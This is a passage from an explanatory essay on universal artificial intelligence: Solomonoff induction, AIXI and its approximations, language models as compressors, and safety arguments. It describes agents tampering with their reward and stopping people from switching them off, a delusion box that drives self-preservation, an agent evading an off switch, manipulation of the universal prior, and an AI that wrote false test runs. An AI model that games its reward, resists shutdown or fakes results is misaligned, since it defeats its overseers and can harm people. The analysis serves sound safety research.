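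The argument extends to AI because developers also select systems by their behaviour. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every test, the test scores can't show which one the system has. A system with the wrong goal could therefore score perfectly in training, then pursue that goal once it had new options. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues named this the inner alignment problem, to distinguish it from the problem of choosing the right score.

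Critics such as Quintin Pope answer that biological evolution is a poor model of how developers train AI. Evolution shaped brains only indirectly, by selecting genomes that fix some initial wiring and a few sources of pleasure and pain. Each brain then learned most of what it knows in a single lifetime. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters that produce the AI's behaviour. Developers can also watch the system, add examples where it goes wrong and train it again, whereas evolution has had almost no time to respond to modern contraception. Pope thinks a person learning from experience is a better comparison, and people do tend to come to value things that their brains rewarded.

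The reply is that the argument holds even if training doesn't closely resemble evolution, as long as several goals fit the same training results. This happens in neural networks too. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards, so no adjustment had favoured one over the other. More training with coins in other places fixes this, but someone has to suspect the problem first.

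The objection partly succeeds for deep learning. Human evolution shows that selection can produce a mind with other goals, but it gives little evidence about how often training will, and experiments on networks are better evidence about that. The objection is much weaker against a plan to evolve minds, because selection would then be the actual method and not an analogy for it. The main difference from natural evolution would be a breeder who could plan ahead. Deliberate breeding can shape motives. Soviet researchers began selecting foxes for tameness in 1959 and had friendly animals within a few generations. But the foxes kept living in the conditions in which the researchers had judged them, and were never intelligent enough to change those conditions.

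### What a breeder of programs can control

The score is the most direct way to steer evolutionary search, and people can use it to select for safety as well as ability. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small programs that read a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The score penalised missed attacks and false alarms, and one of the evolved probes outperformed the standard designs. This works when people can collect labelled examples of what they want to prevent. Honesty is much harder to score in a system that may recognise when people are checking it.

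Breeders also control the environment. They can run candidates in an isolated part of the computer, limit their running time, and vary the test conditions so that a trick that works under only one condition scores badly. AgentDiscover keeps its evaluator outside the agent's workspace so the agent cannot edit its own results. These controls don't show how a candidate will act in situations the tests didn't include.

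The archive records every change, which is how Zhang's group caught the missing markers. It also lets researchers go back to a version from before a fault appeared. The record is useful only while people can keep up with it, and they can review eighty agents but not a million programs. They can read the changes only because these systems evolve ordinary code rather than the weights of a neural network.

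Someone who uses a language model to write the mutations has even less control over the tendencies the model brings to the search. Claude wrote the false test runs in the Darwin Gödel Machine before anyone had selected for them. The search had no access to Claude's weights, so it could only work around this tendency.

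## What would a perfect learner be, and can a computer come close?

Evolutionary search needs a score for general intelligence, and nobody has one. Researchers taking the mathematical route start by defining the goal, which is what an ideal learner would do with unlimited computing power, and then ask how close a real machine can get. Ray Solomonoff worked out the ideal for prediction in the 1960s, and Marcus Hutter extended it to action around 2000.

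### Programs as explanations

Solomonoff's method treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. Suppose the data so far are the digits 010101. A program that prints 01 over and over explains them, and so does one that prints 010101 followed by the binary digits of pi. A program that prints 0111 does not, so the method discards it. Infinitely many programs remain, and the method must give each one a weight.

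Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes Solomonoff's answer as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts with the preference for the simplest one, known as Occam's razor. Solomonoff keeps every program that fits and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight.

The weight is also a probability. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular 10-bit program is 1 in 1,024. The universal prior, M(x), is the chance that a computer running such a random program prints something that begins with x:

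M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), added up over the programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out any program with a shorter beginning that already prints x, so that the same coin tosses aren't counted twice. The probability that the next digit is 0 is M(x0) ÷ M(x), where x0 means x followed by a 0. This works like averaging the predictions of the programs that have been right so far, with more weight on shorter programs.

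Suppose only two programs are left. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 20 bits long and prints 01 fifteen times, then nothing but 1s. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. Both print the same first 30 digits, so the method predicts those with certainty. The shorter program then prints 0 as the 31st digit and the longer one prints 1, so the method gives 0 a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

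If the digit is 0, the longer program drops out. If it is 1, the shorter program drops out and the longer one has all the remaining weight. In the second case, the method recovers from its mistake after one digit because it had kept the less likely program.

Among all possible programs, there are some that break the pattern after any given number of repetitions. But a program that prints 01 *n* times and then does something else has to contain the number *n*, and most large numbers take many bits to write. So the longer the pattern lasts, the less weight is usually left on programs that would break it at the next digit.

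### Why the errors run out

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of 01 have low complexity, since a short program can print them. Most strings can't be shortened much. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 of the strings with n bits can be shortened by more than ten bits.

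Complexity limits the total error of Solomonoff's method. Suppose some program produces an endless sequence of digits, and the shortest such program has K bits. At each step, let m be the probability that the method gave to the digit that actually came. A perfect prediction has m = 1. Hutter shows that the squared shortfalls, added up over the whole endless sequence, stay below a fixed limit:

Σ (1 − m)² ≤ ½ ln 2 × K, or about 0.35 K

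For a 20-bit program, the limit is about 7. An endless sum can stay finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so m must approach 1.

This is because the correct program is never ruled out, so its weight stays at 2^(−K) and M(x) can never fall below that. But M(x) is also the product of all the values of m so far. Whenever the method gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves, and this can happen no more than K times. In the example with two programs, the unexpected 31st digit used about ten of the twenty halvings that a 20-bit program allows. Taking logarithms of the same product gives Hutter's formula, because (1 − m)² is never greater than −½ ln m.

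The bound limits the total size of the errors but not when they occur, so the method can be right a million times and then assign a high probability to a wrong prediction.

A similar bound applies when chance plays a part. Nobody can predict each toss of a biased coin, but the method's probabilities approach the coin's true ones. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives a short proof of a more general version. It measures error by log loss, which is log₂(1/m) bits for a digit given probability m, so a digit given a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits. The total log loss of Solomonoff's method exceeds any rival program's by at most the rival's length in bits. This bound can be very large. If the best weather-forecasting program is ten million bits long, the bound allows the ideal learner's total loss to be ten million bits higher.

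### AIXI: adding actions to predictions

A predictor only watches, whereas an agent changes what happens next. Hutter's agent, AIXI, interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a and receives a perception x, which includes a number r, the reward. It knows nothing about the environment at the start except that some program generates it. In cycle k, AIXI chooses:

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{xₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{xₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

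The braces show what each step ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is Solomonoff's weight for a program q, which now stands for a whole environment.
- Σ{q} adds up the weights of all the programs that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with the perceptions x₁ to xₘ. Programs that contradict what AIXI has already seen contribute nothing.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from the present cycle to the last one, m.
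- Each Σ{x} averages over what AIXI might perceive next, and each max{a} assumes that it will then take the best action in the light of what it has seen.
- arg max{aₖ} picks the present action that leads to the highest total.

Suppose AIXI has two buttons, and the left one always gives 1 point. Two programs fit everything AIXI has seen so far. Under the 5-bit program, the right button gives nothing, and under the 7-bit program it gives 3 points. The shorter program has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. With one press left, the right button gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, so AIXI presses the left one. With ten presses left, pressing only the left button scores 10 points. Trying the right one first scores 30 points if the 7-bit program is right and 9 if it isn't, an average of 13.2. AIXI therefore tries the right button first. It explores because it plans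 ahead, although nobody programmed it to be curious.

AIXI has no guarantee as strong as the one for prediction, and Hutter gives two examples that show why. In the first, one of two actions leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and the other to "hell", where every later reward is 0. An agent without advance information has to guess, and it can't recover from a wrong guess.

In the second example, only one of a very large number of actions earns a reward, as when guessing a password. A 30-bit password has about a billion possibilities. A predictor sees the right answer after each mistake, so it would need no more than about thirty mistakes to learn the password. An agent that learns only that its guess was wrong may have to try nearly all of the billion possibilities. Turing had made the same point about teaching a child by punishment alone.

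### What the theory assumes

The assumption about the world is weak. It requires only that some program can calculate the probabilities of what happens, which seems to be true of every physical law people have used to make predictions.

The assumption about reward is harder to meet, because in every cycle someone has to supply a number that reflects what the builders want. Hutter expected people to give the rewards, but the theory doesn't explain how to choose them or how to stop an agent from taking control of the reward signal.

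AIXI has no built-in architecture for vision, language or memory, so it has to find all its structure in one stream of data. It doesn't have to discover everything by experiment, though. Hutter points out that the relevant complexity is how complex the world remains given the data the agent has already seen. If its builders let it read an encyclopaedia first, a program that describes the world can reuse the contents, and the part left to learn may be short.

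### Why no computer can run it

No finite amount of computing power would be enough to run Solomonoff's method or AIXI exactly. Chedid (2026) explains in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* that a computer can run more and more programs and add the weight of each one that prints x. The running total rises towards M(x). But some programs run for a long time without printing anything, and no general method can tell which of them will eventually print x, so there is no way to know how much weight is missing. A prediction divides one such total by another, so it can be too high or too low.

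Another argument shows that no program can match Solomonoff's method, however it calculates its predictions. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a program that contains a copy of it, uses it to find the more likely next digit and prints the other one. The predictor is wrong at every step, although the program that produces the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor. Solomonoff's method would make only a limited number of mistakes on the same sequence. Every practical version will therefore fail to learn some sequences that the ideal could learn.

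### The choice of reference machine

The weights also depend on the programming language. A pattern that takes 10 bits to describe in one language may take 110 in another. Using Solomonoff's method therefore requires choosing a reference machine, the universal computer whose programs it counts, and the theory doesn't specify which one to choose.

With enough data, the choice of universal computer matters little for prediction, because any universal computer can run an interpreter for another's language. If the interpreter takes 100 bits, no program becomes more than 100 bits longer, and the limit on the number of errors rises by the same amount. But the interpreter's length has no upper limit, so for any given amount of data, a sufficiently bad choice of computer can make the error limit useless.

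AIXI has no such protection, as Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). For any computable policy, even doing nothing for ever, they built a reference machine that makes AIXI follow it. The machine gives about 99% of the weight to one environment, which behaves exactly as AIXI would otherwise expect while the agent follows the policy, but permanently stops all rewards the first time the agent deviates.

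If rewards lie between 0 and 1, disobeying is worth less than 0.01 on average, because AIXI assigns only a 1% chance to being outside the special environment. It therefore obeys whenever it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. If it is outside the special environment, it never finds out, because obeying produces the same evidence either way. Leike and Hutter call the prior that causes this behavior the dogmatic prior.

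Another choice of machine produces the indifference prior, under which an agent with a fixed lifetime rates every action as equally good. The machine uses random bits at the start of each program to scramble the agent's actions, so on average the choice of action makes no difference. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a third bad prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting.

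These results also undermine a measure of intelligence that Hutter had proposed with Shane Legg. The measure adds up an agent's rewards in all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI scores close to the minimum on some universal Turing machines (UTMs), and any computable policy can score close to the maximum on some UTM. In 2003, Hutter had offered strong arguments that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. The 2015 paper calls AIXI "a relative theory, dependent on the choice of the UTM".

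The dogmatic machine is deliberately adversarial, and nobody would choose it by accident. On an ordinary machine, describing the punishing environment would take extra bits to specify the policy and the punishment. But nobody has found a definition of a "natural" machine that excludes the bad ones. Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration as a remedy. This would show the agent that the punishment isn't real, but it would be fatal in an environment where it is. The result therefore counts more against AIXI as a definition of perfect intelligence than against practical agents, whose builders have to choose a prior anyway.

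### Levin search, AIXItl and MC-AIXI-CTW

In 1973, Leonid Levin published a computable relative of Solomonoff's method, now called Levin search. It applies to problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program of ℓ bits the fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time. If a 20-bit program would solve the problem in one second, the search finds the solution within about a million seconds, or twelve days. No other method is faster by more than a constant factor, but that factor doubles with each extra bit in the best program. For a 40-bit program that takes one second, the search could need 35,000 years.

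Hutter's own computable version is AIXItl. It considers only agents whose programs are at most l bits long and take at most time t for each decision. Each program must output an estimate of its expected reward, and AIXItl accepts only programs proven never to overestimate it. In each cycle, it follows the program with the highest estimate. Hutter shows that, by this standard of provable reward, AIXItl is at least as good as any agent within the same limits.

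AIXItl's running time per cycle is of the order of t × 2^l. If programs are 100 bits long, about a dozen letters of text, and each runs for a microsecond, one decision would take roughly three million times the age of the universe. AIXItl shows that a computable optimum exists, but nobody could run it for programs of a useful length.

Joel Veness and colleagues gave up universality to build an agent that a computer can run. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) introduced the agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, and the shorter *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) presented it as the first practical agent built from the theory. MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the two parts of AIXI's formula that are impossible to compute in practice.

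The first replacement is context tree weighting (CTW), which is used instead of the sum over all programs. A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits, using counts of what followed them before. It may use more of the preceding bits in some contexts than in others. CTW averages the predictions of all such trees up to a fixed depth, giving smaller trees more weight. The number of trees is enormous, but they share so many parts that an update takes only one step per level of depth.

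Second, Monte Carlo tree search replaces the average over every possible future. It uses the model to simulate a sample of futures and runs more simulations of actions that have looked good so far.

Without being told the rules, the agent learned several small games from observations and rewards:

- In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent played rock again whenever it had just won with rock, and otherwise played at random. The agent learned to take advantage of this habit.
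- Kuhn poker uses a deck of three cards, but good play still requires bluffing.
- In a grid of 4 × 4 squares, the agent had to find its way to a goal.
- The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could not see the whole maze. It improved a great deal but did not play perfectly.

Veness and colleagues' agent learned different games without redesign, which was unusual at the time. They say it largely preserves AIXI's generality, but its context tree can only count what followed recent bits. It can't represent a rule such as "the digits of pi", however much data it gets, and AIXI's claim to universality depends on including every such rule.

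### What the newer universal agents prove

AIXI learns a model of its environment and plans with it. Many practical learning systems skip both steps and learn directly how much reward tends to follow each action. Nobody had proved that such a model-free agent could be optimal in general environments until Kim and Lee did so for an agent they call AIQI, in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (February 2026).

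AIQI applies universal induction to its own future rewards. It predicts the total reward over a fixed number of steps for each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but in a small fraction of cycles it acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. AIXI lacks this guarantee because it explores only when its prior implies that exploring is worthwhile.

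The proof compares AIQI with the best any agent could do from the same position. An agent already in Hutter's hell therefore counts as optimal, because nothing better is available there. If a fatal action remains available, an agent that keeps acting at random will eventually take it. The proof also gives no limit on how long learning takes.

It also requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the correct prediction must be among those the agent considers. But the correct prediction of AIQI's rewards depends on what AIQI will do, which depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee avoid this circular dependence with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that gives consistent answers about programs that may themselves consult it. No computer can fully implement one.

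AIQI is worse than AIXI at learning from someone else's behaviour. Suppose a task of several steps gives a reward of 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise, while a safe alternative gives 0.2. If AIQI learns from a clumsy player who completes the task one time in ten, it estimates that starting the task has an expected reward of 0.1 and chooses the safe alternative. AIXI would learn how the task works and complete it.

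Kim and Lee also built a working version of AIQI using context trees and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the grid. With the same computing time, AIQI did better on all three because it spends no time on planning. Kim and Lee had reduced MC-AIXI-CTW's planning in the grid to save time, and they note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play these games optimally with far more computation.

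Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, address a different gap in the theory. AIXI treats itself as separate from the world and considers only worlds that a computer can calculate. No computer can calculate AIXI itself, so its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI. Two such agents could therefore never form correct beliefs about each other.

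Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, designed agents that predict their own actions as well as their perceptions. Each hypothesis an agent considers describes a whole universe with the agent inside it. The researchers prove that if an agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give the true universe some probability above zero, its predictions become accurate and it ends up doing nearly the best it can according to those beliefs. They then use reflective oracles to construct universal agents that meet this condition even when they have to predict one another.

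They also prove that an agent whose prior favours short programs will expect other agents to resemble it. A universe with two copies of the same agent has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the program can contain the agent once and reuse it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. An agent that faces an exact copy of itself can take its own decision as evidence of what the copy will do, and cooperate. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is rational, since neither choice causes the other.

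Both papers enlarge the theory without bringing a computable ideal any closer. They replace one thing that no computer can do with another.

### Predicting and compressing are the same task

The theory has had more influence on practical AI through its link with data compression. A method called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. Suppose a model predicts a three-letter message one letter at a time, and gives the letters that actually occur probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛. The first letter gets half of the interval from 0 to 1, the second gets a quarter of that half, and the third gets an eighth of that quarter. The final interval is 1/64 wide, and six binary digits are enough to identify it. A receiver with the same model can work out the letters from those digits.

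A letter with probability p therefore takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is its log loss. A better model that gave each of the three letters a probability of ½ would need only three bits. We can also turn a compressor into a predictor by adding each possible next letter to the text, compressing each result, and assigning higher probabilities to the letters that give shorter files.

Developers train language models to reduce this log loss, which also trains the models to compress text. The shortest length to which a file can be compressed is its Kolmogorov complexity, apart from a constant that depends on the reference machine. In this sense, language model training and Solomonoff's method have the same objective.

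Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested the link in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind had trained mainly on text. With arithmetic coding, Chinchilla compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a standard image format, compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, a standard audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. The model had learned regularities from text that carried over to quite different data.

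These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than the files it compressed. Solomonoff's weights depend on the length of the whole program, so by that standard the model would be a very poor explanation of one small file. It makes sense only as an explanation of a very large body of data, because the 140 gigabytes are then spread over all of that data.

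In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train neural networks to imitate Solomonoff's method directly, using the output of random programs run on a universal computer as training data. The networks learned to predict the output of new programs, larger networks predicted better, and some of the skill carried over to other kinds of sequence. This is good evidence that a neural network can learn part of what universal induction does when the data come from random programs, but language models learn from human writing, which is a very different source.

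### Are language models rough universal inductors?

Wan and Mei make the strongest version of the claim in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), arguing that reducing a model's training loss brings it closer to the universal prior. They treat a trained model, together with the compressed code for a text, as a program that prints the text. Training shortens the code, which increases the program's weight in Solomonoff's sum.

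Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, accept the construction but not the conclusion. The model's programs are only some of those that print the text, so their weight gives a lower limit on the total. Raising that limit doesn't show that the weight of the other programs has become negligible. A later version of Wan and Mei's argument assumes that the limit is close to the total, which is most of what it has to prove.

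Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 language models of up to 35 billion parameters on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared each model with a predictor that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A mixture that gives this predictor a tenth of its weight can never fall more than log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits behind it. The same guarantee limits the errors of Solomonoff's method. After 24 digits, every model was more than 3.32 bits behind on its worst sequence. The best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

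The limit of 3.32 bits assumes that the counting predictor gets a tenth of the mixture's weight. A universal mixture could give it a thousandth and fall ten bits behind. In longer runs of 256 digits, the three models closest to the limit settled at between 7 and 13 bits behind. Three others kept falling further behind, which is better evidence against the claim, though they might have settled in a longer run. The test also left out any probability that a model gave to something other than the three digits, which in one case was 83% of the total.

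A smaller experiment by the same group distinguished predicting the next bit well from finding the rule that generates the sequence. The researchers showed several predictors the first 16 bits of a sequence and asked for the next 64. A small neural network and a context-tree method both got about 54% right, barely better than guessing, although the context trees had a far lower log loss on the next bit. A method that averaged over a list of possible generating programs got 75%, but it had the large advantage that the correct program was on the list. Giving shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff would, reduced the score to 65%. The result supports searching through programs more than it supports preferring short ones.

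Young instead objects that Solomonoff's method has no training stage. It predicts one sequence from a fixed prior, whereas a language model first learns from a vast collection of separate texts and then continues a new one. Joining the texts into one long sequence would impose a meaningless order on them. Young's alternative starts with a range of reference machines and uses the training texts to shift weight towards the machines that suit those texts. Its average excess error provably falls to zero as the collection grows. In this theory, pretraining is the step that replaces an arbitrary reference machine with one suited to human writing. However, the proof covers an ideal method that no computer can run, not the networks that people train.

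Attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from earlier words, somewhat resembles Solomonoff's weighted vote. Chedid shows that it can compute a Bayesian average under certain assumptions. But this average is over sources of information in the text, not over programs, and it doesn't ensure accurate prediction because it may lose information that the next word depends on.

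The claim is therefore right about what language models are trained to do, but much weaker as a description of how they do it. A universal inductor would achieve low log loss, but a predictor can also achieve it on ordinary text by learning that text's regularities. Nobody has shown that a language model considers anything like all programs, or that it has Solomonoff's guarantee on unfamiliar data.

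A basic language model also does a limited amount of computation for each word, so it can't run a long program before it answers. Newer systems largely overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps or by writing and running a program. They can then find and test explicit rules, which is closer to what Solomonoff had in mind. But they try only the few programs that their training makes likely, rather than every program in order of length.

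## What would an agent built on universal induction do?

Nobody can run AIXI, but its definition is exact enough for people to derive much of what it would do. The reward it maximises is a number in its stream of perceptions, which leaves room for reward tampering, where an agent seizes or alters the signal instead of doing the intended task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes tampering from reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly written reward function. Better reward functions can in principle prevent gaming, but tampering bypasses or changes the function, however good it is. In the video game Super Mario World, for example, a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory program itself a higher score.

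### The box and the camera

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a capable enough agent would tamper with its reward. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, gives a short version of the argument, in which a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that says how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The box is always right, so the builders have no trouble specifying what they want.

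After a while, two explanations fit everything the agent has seen: its reward equals either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To find out which is right, the agent can hold a card with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the card, so the agent drops the first explanation and tries to control what the camera sees.

Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on the odds and on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of 10%, and ordinary work earns 0.6 a day. If the reward depends on the camera, a card showing 1 earns 1 a day. If it depends on the box, the agent earns nothing on the day of the test. Over 100 days, work alone earns 60. Testing the card first earns either 100 or 59.4, for an expected total of about 63.5. The test is worthwhile if the agent plans at least 14 days ahead. If the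 camera explanation had a probability of one in a million, the agent would have to plan about 4,100 years ahead.

A card alone won't keep the reward high, because people would notice and switch the agent off. Changing the number in its own memory would fail for the same reason. The agent therefore also needs to stop people from interfering. Even then, the camera would still be at risk from things like asteroids, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce that risk. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, including what they need to grow food.

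In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen goes through the argument's six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of finding out.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its builders intended.
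4. Experiments are cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it secure control of the signal.
6. The agent would beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

AIXI forms hypotheses and plans in this way by definition. Whether the other premises hold depends on its prior, its situation and how far ahead it plans.

### Where the argument can fail

Cohen thinks an agent that only plays chess would have a strong enough bias. "I get a reward for winning" is a much simpler explanation than one involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess, so the agent wouldn't waste a move testing which is true. The bias is less likely to prevent such a test if the agent's work already requires it to understand computers and cameras, because the camera explanation may then need only a few extra bits.

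Builders could try to add a bias by showing the agent some cards in training and marking those rewards as false. But the mark is also a signal, such as a button press, so the agent can adopt the slightly longer explanation "what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". Cohen doesn't rule out that repeated additions could make the explanation too complex for the agent to give it much weight.

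A short planning horizon gives an agent less reason to experiment, as the example with the card shows. An agent that maximizes only the next hour's reward also has little time to take over anything. It might still find a way to stop the clock that ends the hour, so builders have to consider how long that would take.

Builders can also change how the agent plans. Cohen and Hutter designed a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its plausible models predicts. If it considers enough models, at least one will predict a low reward for anything as unusual as holding up a card, so the agent leaves the camera alone.

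The claim that some plan would give the agent secure control is empirical, and no theorem about AIXI supports it. The podcast's host objected that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. If no such plan exists, a rational agent may behave well because tampering would get it switched off. But it would still have a reason to tamper if it became strong enough to avoid being switched off. Cohen doubts that other reward-seeking agents could guard against this, since a more capable agent could offer to secure their rewards too.

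### The delusion box

An earlier version of the problem needs no camera. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a 2011 paper, gave AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", a device that an agent can program to change its own perceptions before they arrive. They asked which of four agents would use it:

- A reward-seeking agent sets its reward to the maximum.
- A goal-seeking agent feeds itself the observations that count as reaching the goal.
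- A prediction-seeking agent, which wants to predict its next perception correctly, replaces the world with a sequence that is easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because its own output teaches it nothing about the world outside.

Ring and Orseau calculate how sure the reward-seeking agent must be that it has a delusion box before it will use it. Let P be that probability and r the average reward the agent expects without using the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is 0.5.

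Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always sets its reward to 0. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. The reward-seeking agent can falsify its reward and still see the rest of the world clearly, so it can watch for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because their delusions keep them from seeing danger.

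Ring and Orseau acknowledge that most of these results are informal arguments. They recommend the knowledge-seeking agent as a basis for AGI because it does what its designers intended. But nothing in its goal protects people, and it might learn a great deal from experiments that harm them.

Bill Hibbard proposed a different remedy in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. The agent would value states of the world, as its model represents them, instead of its perceptions. It would then gain nothing from a delusion box, because its model would show that only its perceptions had changed. The remedy requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes design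 principles that remove the incentive to tamper with either the reward function or its inputs.

Cole Wyeth and Hutter have since extended AIXI to more general goals. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proves that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function. A utility function assigns a value to each possible history, and the agent's builders still have to write it. If it refers to people or diamonds, they also have to identify those things in a model the agent learned for itself.

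### An agent outside its own world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can affect the player's brain. AIXI likewise assumes that nothing in its environment can change how it chooses actions, and none of its hypotheses contains AIXI itself.

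AIXI therefore can't represent a technician rewriting its code, and would expect to go on choosing the best actions afterwards. It can represent destruction crudely, because some of the programs it considers stop producing perceptions. How bad destruction seems to it depends on the reward scale. If missing rewards count as 0 and ordinary rewards run from 0 to 1, being cut off is the worst possible outcome. If the builders subtract 1 from every ordinary reward, being cut off becomes the best possible outcome, although the task is the same. AIXI can't correct such a mistake by experience, because it learns nothing once destroyed.

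This makes AIXI careless with its own hardware. It might also leave its off switch alone because it doesn't connect the switch with itself, but people couldn't rely on that, since AIXI could learn from manuals or temporary shutdowns that rewards stop when someone uses the switch. Giving the agent a better understanding of its situation could make matters worse. Ring and Orseau's agent protects its code because it knows that the environment can change that code.

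Later designs fix part of the problem. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, a version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that relies on reflective oracles, partly because a computer with unlimited time could approximate it more and more closely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues provide a similar fix. These designs improve how an agent predicts itself, but they give little indication of how a real agent, with limited computation, would treat damage or upgrades to its hardware.

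Orseau and Ring's 2012 proposal went furthest, treating the agent as a set of bits inside the computation that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to cover every problem of embedding, but doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. They also studied the most direct fix, which is to predict both actions and perceptions with one universal distribution. If an adversary picks the actions, the resulting agent can fail to learn even a world that just repeats each action back to it. Nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would ever cause this failure.

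### Could someone inside a hypothesis manipulate the agent?

AIXI's hypotheses do not include AIXI itself, but they may include other intelligent beings. In a 2016 essay, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such beings could influence the predictions of anyone who used the universal prior.

The prior includes short programs that compute whole universes from simple laws, and intelligent life may evolve in some of those universes. To predict an agent's data, such a program must also specify where in its universe to read the output. Beings there who understood this could work out which agents in other universes were likely to use the prior for important decisions. They could then write predictions for those agents in a place that takes few bits to specify. If these were correct for long enough, the program would keep its weight.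 At a critical moment, the beings could make a false prediction that led the agent to do what they wanted.

The beings' program competes with one that computes our universe and reads the agent's camera. Suppose the laws of physics take 400 bits in both programs, and picking out one camera in our universe takes 300. The beings need to consider only agents worth influencing, so they might pick out this one with 200 bits, plus 50 to specify where they write. Their program would then be 50 bits shorter, giving it about a million billion times the weight. These figures are invented, and nobody knows whether the real ones would favour the beings.

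The beings might need to mislead a predictor only once, for example by falsely predicting that a dangerous machine is safe. Each false prediction reduces their program's weight, which limits how often they could do this, but they could choose when.

The beings would also need enormous computing power to predict our world. The universal prior does not account for this, but Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior penalises long running times and would give their program less weight. Other critics argue that the beings would have to guess our reference machine, and that civilisations with different aims might make conflicting predictions.

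Christiano's argument is a reason to doubt that the universal prior is an ideal worth copying. But the argument is a poor forecast of what real machines will do, because no practical method searches through programs that contain civilisations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a more practical version of the worry, in which an agent looking for a good way to solve a problem creates a subprogram with its own goals.

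### What researchers have proved about safer agents

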